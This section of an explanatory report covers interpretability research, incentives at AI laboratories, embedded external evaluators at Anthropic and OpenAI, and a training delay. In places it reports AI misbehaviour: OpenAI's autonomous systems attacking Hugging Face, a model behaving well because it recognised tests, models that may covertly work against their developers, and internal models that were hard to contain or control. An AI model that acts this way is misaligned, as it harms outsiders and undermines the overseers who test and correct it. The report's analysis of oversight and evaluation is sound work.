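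The Bank of England published the newest edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. By then, 86 percent of firms were using AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). Other companies provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网财经 summarises a Financial Times report. The same article reports that only 24 percent of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

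The 24 percent can't be compared directly with the 34 percent from 2024, because one figure covers outside systems and the other covers all the AI a firm uses. Only about 100 firms completed the 2026 survey, and they assessed themselves. A firm that wants to look competent to its regulator will probably overstate its understanding, so the true share may be lower. If so, many of the firms' named managers are responsible for systems their staff could not explain to them.

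Firms seem to be responding by limiting what AI is allowed to do. 凤凰网财经 reports that 80 percent of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected to let agents carry out trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide on trades on its own. That is a reasonable precaution with a system nobody fully understands, as long as the person who approves each trade has the time and information to refuse it. It is harder to apply to a credit model that scores thousands of applicants a day, because reviewing each decision properly would use up most of the savings that led the lender to automate.

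## Who bears the cost inside an AI laboratory?

Most British financial firms rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances that outside AI systems are safe, so much depends on how well the suppliers understand what they sell. The supplier of a language model is often a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Its staff can examine a model more closely than any customer can, but they can't follow how it reaches an answer either.

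### What takes the place of a readable model

No scorecard can replace a language model, so a laboratory's only option is to make its models easier to understand. It can test how they behave, monitor what they do in use and study their internal workings.

Researchers call the study of those workings *mechanistic interpretability*. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes it as building tools that turn a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, into concepts a person can understand. In one of the paper's examples, researchers found patterns inside a language model that corresponded to ideas such as deception and unsafe code. They could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening these patterns, but the researchers acknowledged that the tools were still far from clearly improving safety.

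Business customers have fewer options because they usually reach a model over the internet, without receiving its weights. They can test its answers but can't study how it produces them. A bank can check whether a model summarises loan applications correctly, but if the laboratory updates the model, the bank has to check again without knowing exactly what changed.

### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a laboratory's shares are worth $400 billion. Studying a new model for six more weeks would let a rival get ahead, which would cut the value of those shares by 1 percent, or $4 billion. A serious accident would halve their value and do another $600 billion of harm to people outside the company.

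The delay costs shareholders $4 billion and an accident would cost them $200 billion, so they gain from the delay if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 2 percentage points. If the harm to outsiders counts too, an accident would cost $800 billion, and lowering its chance by half a percentage point is enough to offset the cost of the delay.

A researcher with $2 million of the shares would lose $20,000 from the delay and $1 million from the accident, so the researcher's threshold is also 2 percentage points. Shares therefore align employees' interests with the company's more closely than the yearly bonus did for the lender's team lead. But shares give employees no financial reason to count the harm to outsiders, and anyone who sells before the accident avoids the loss.

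Nobody can say whether six weeks of study would lower the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points or by 0.2, and people who hold shares have a reason to believe the smaller figure. The laboratory's safety and interpretability teams may hold shares too, and like a bank's model validators, they get little credit for the accidents they prevent.

People who never bought anything from the laboratory can also bear the cost. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the details alarmed people in the field. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. A laboratory can therefore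 harm outsiders before it decides whether to release a model. Lawsuits like those the states have brought over ChatGPT may make a laboratory pay for harm to the public, but usually years later.

### What a laboratory gains from interpretability research

Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39 percent dealt with improving the human feedback that companies use in training, and 24 percent with mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic produced twelve of the interpretability papers. The count may overstate interpretability's share because it leaves out unpublished work, and companies can publish interpretability research without helping anyone attack their models.

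The same analysis compared what the companies stood to gain from human feedback and from interpretability. Human feedback brought quick benefits because it made chatbots more helpful. The gains from interpretability were less certain. Most customers would not notice it, though impressive results could attract skilled researchers. Understanding a model might also help a company improve it, but nobody could predict how.

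The prospect of regulation could make a company more or less willing to work on interpretability. If governments required AI decisions to be explainable, a company that understood its models would have an advantage. But a company might also worry that progress on interpretability would encourage governments to impose such a rule. Internal memos about a product flaw pose a similar problem, because learning more about a product can add to a company's legal duties.

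Regulators have so far put little pressure on laboratories. Lenders can usually meet their explanation duties with attributions, the European Union has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, and American regulators left generative AI out of their model guidance for banks.

The commercial reward for interpretability looks larger than it did in 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to win business in industries that need to explain their decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability company, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. A better reputation alone probably wouldn't justify that price, though the purchase would also have brought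 OpenAI some scarce researchers.

### Interpretability in release decisions

Laboratories have started to use interpretability when assessing models before release. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and described the work in the model's system card, the report a laboratory publishes alongside a new model. In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour was weaker evidence than it seemed.

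Researchers located patterns inside a model that were linked to recognising a test, suppressed them and ran the tests again. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, although some of the worst behaviour was still rarer than in earlier models. Interpretability helped researchers assess whether the model behaved better because it recognised a test, which ordinary testing could not settle, but it was only one piece of evidence. No major laboratory appears to have made understanding a model a condition of releasing it.

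Some of the other evidence has been crude. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, judged that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

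On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. So part of the evidence that the model was safe came from letting the public use it.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same.

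EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for two of them, and Mowshowitz quotes the plans for the others.

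| Assessor and laboratory | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can't veto findings, but it can require redactions in preset categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
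| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

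OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Goodfire's work is the only part of the programme devoted mainly to interpretability, and Goodfire acts more as a consultant than an inspector. This may be the best way to make the models easier to understand, since the researchers who receive its findings can act on them at once. It helps customers less, because they see only what Goodfire publishes.

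Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone like the employee who found the fault at AXA Rosenberg therefore couldn't speak to the assessors in confidence.

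Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's first results from inside Anthropic show how redaction works in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times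 the old rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is a stronger reason for secrecy than most, because publishing the evidence might increase the risk METR was assessing. But readers have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning, as METR's staff once had to take Anthropic's.

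METR disagreed with Anthropic in public despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold set by Anthropic.

### Can an assessor stop a release?

The published terms don't give any assessor the power to stop a release. At OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to it. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. An assessor with a serious finding therefore has to persuade the committee, much as a bank's validator has to persuade a senior manager.

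Assessors have less reason than a validator to approve a model. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and METR took none from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. But they need the laboratory to keep giving them access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's public criticism of Anthropic in May and November is evidence that it isn't there only for show, but outsiders can't tell whether a more independent assessor would have been harsher.

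Skill in validating models is a bigger problem in a laboratory than in a bank. A bank's validator can compare a credit model's predictions with the loans that defaulted, but a laboratory has no record of past catastrophes to compare a frontier model with. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A laboratory can report good scores on tests of behaviour, but training may have just taught the model to do well on those tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make assessments hard to compare, EconoTimes reports.

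Assessors fall furthest short of bank supervisors in power. A bank examiner works for a government and can still act against unsafe practices after the changes of April 2026. An assessor applies pressure mainly by publishing its findings, and the laboratory controls part of what the assessor may publish. Amodei seems to accept that voluntary access isn't enough. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include embedded evaluators with employee-like access.

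### What the training delay cost

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect its weights from theft.

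Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic loses business to rivals as a result, its investors and employees with shares bear most of the cost. Business customers may also wait longer for a better model. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, which could reduce sales sooner than the training delay does.

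The public may gain little from a delay at one company. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this one would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, which does not bind its rivals. Writing for the project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Six weeks of better security could still prevent a theft, a benefit that the project's estimate doesn't measure.

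Opacity caused only part of the delay. The risk of theft doesn't depend on it, because a thief could steal the weights of a model that everyone understood. Alignment is more closely connected to opacity, because staff who can't see why a model behaves well in tests need more time to find out whether it will behave well elsewhere. Amodei's essay links the danger of losing control of a model to "how well we can look inside it", how carefully developers train it, and how willing they are to hold it back.

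### Employees who left and employees who stayed

In 2026, some of the cost fell on employees who no longer trusted their company's decisions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he warned AI could cause human extinction and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, then put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

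David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

An employee who resigns gives up a salary and often unvested shares. Staying and objecting can also damage a career, as it can at other technology companies. When a critic leaves, the laboratory loses someone who knew its models, and if the most worried employees leave first, those who remain will on average be less inclined to object. This loss doesn't appear in any accounts, and it makes outside assessors more important.

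These resignations are weak evidence about opacity in particular, because Robinson's complaint about culture and Coxon's charge of irresponsibility would both still stand if OpenAI could explain every output of its models. A company can understand a danger and accept it anyway, as AXA Rosenberg did when it kept running a model with a known fault.

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) describes worries that have more to do with opacity. Many employees at both companies reportedly no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

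Staff may understand a model they can't control, but a model's behaviour is harder to fix if they don't know what causes it. Employees who favour a fix might be able to learn from better interpretability whether they are right. Better interpretability would not settle how much risk the company may impose on everyone else in the meantime.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's last point. A bank's validators can wait for the launch date because an untested credit model can't refuse anyone a loan until the bank starts using it. A laboratory's staff already use the model while they study it, so they may need to object before its training has finished.
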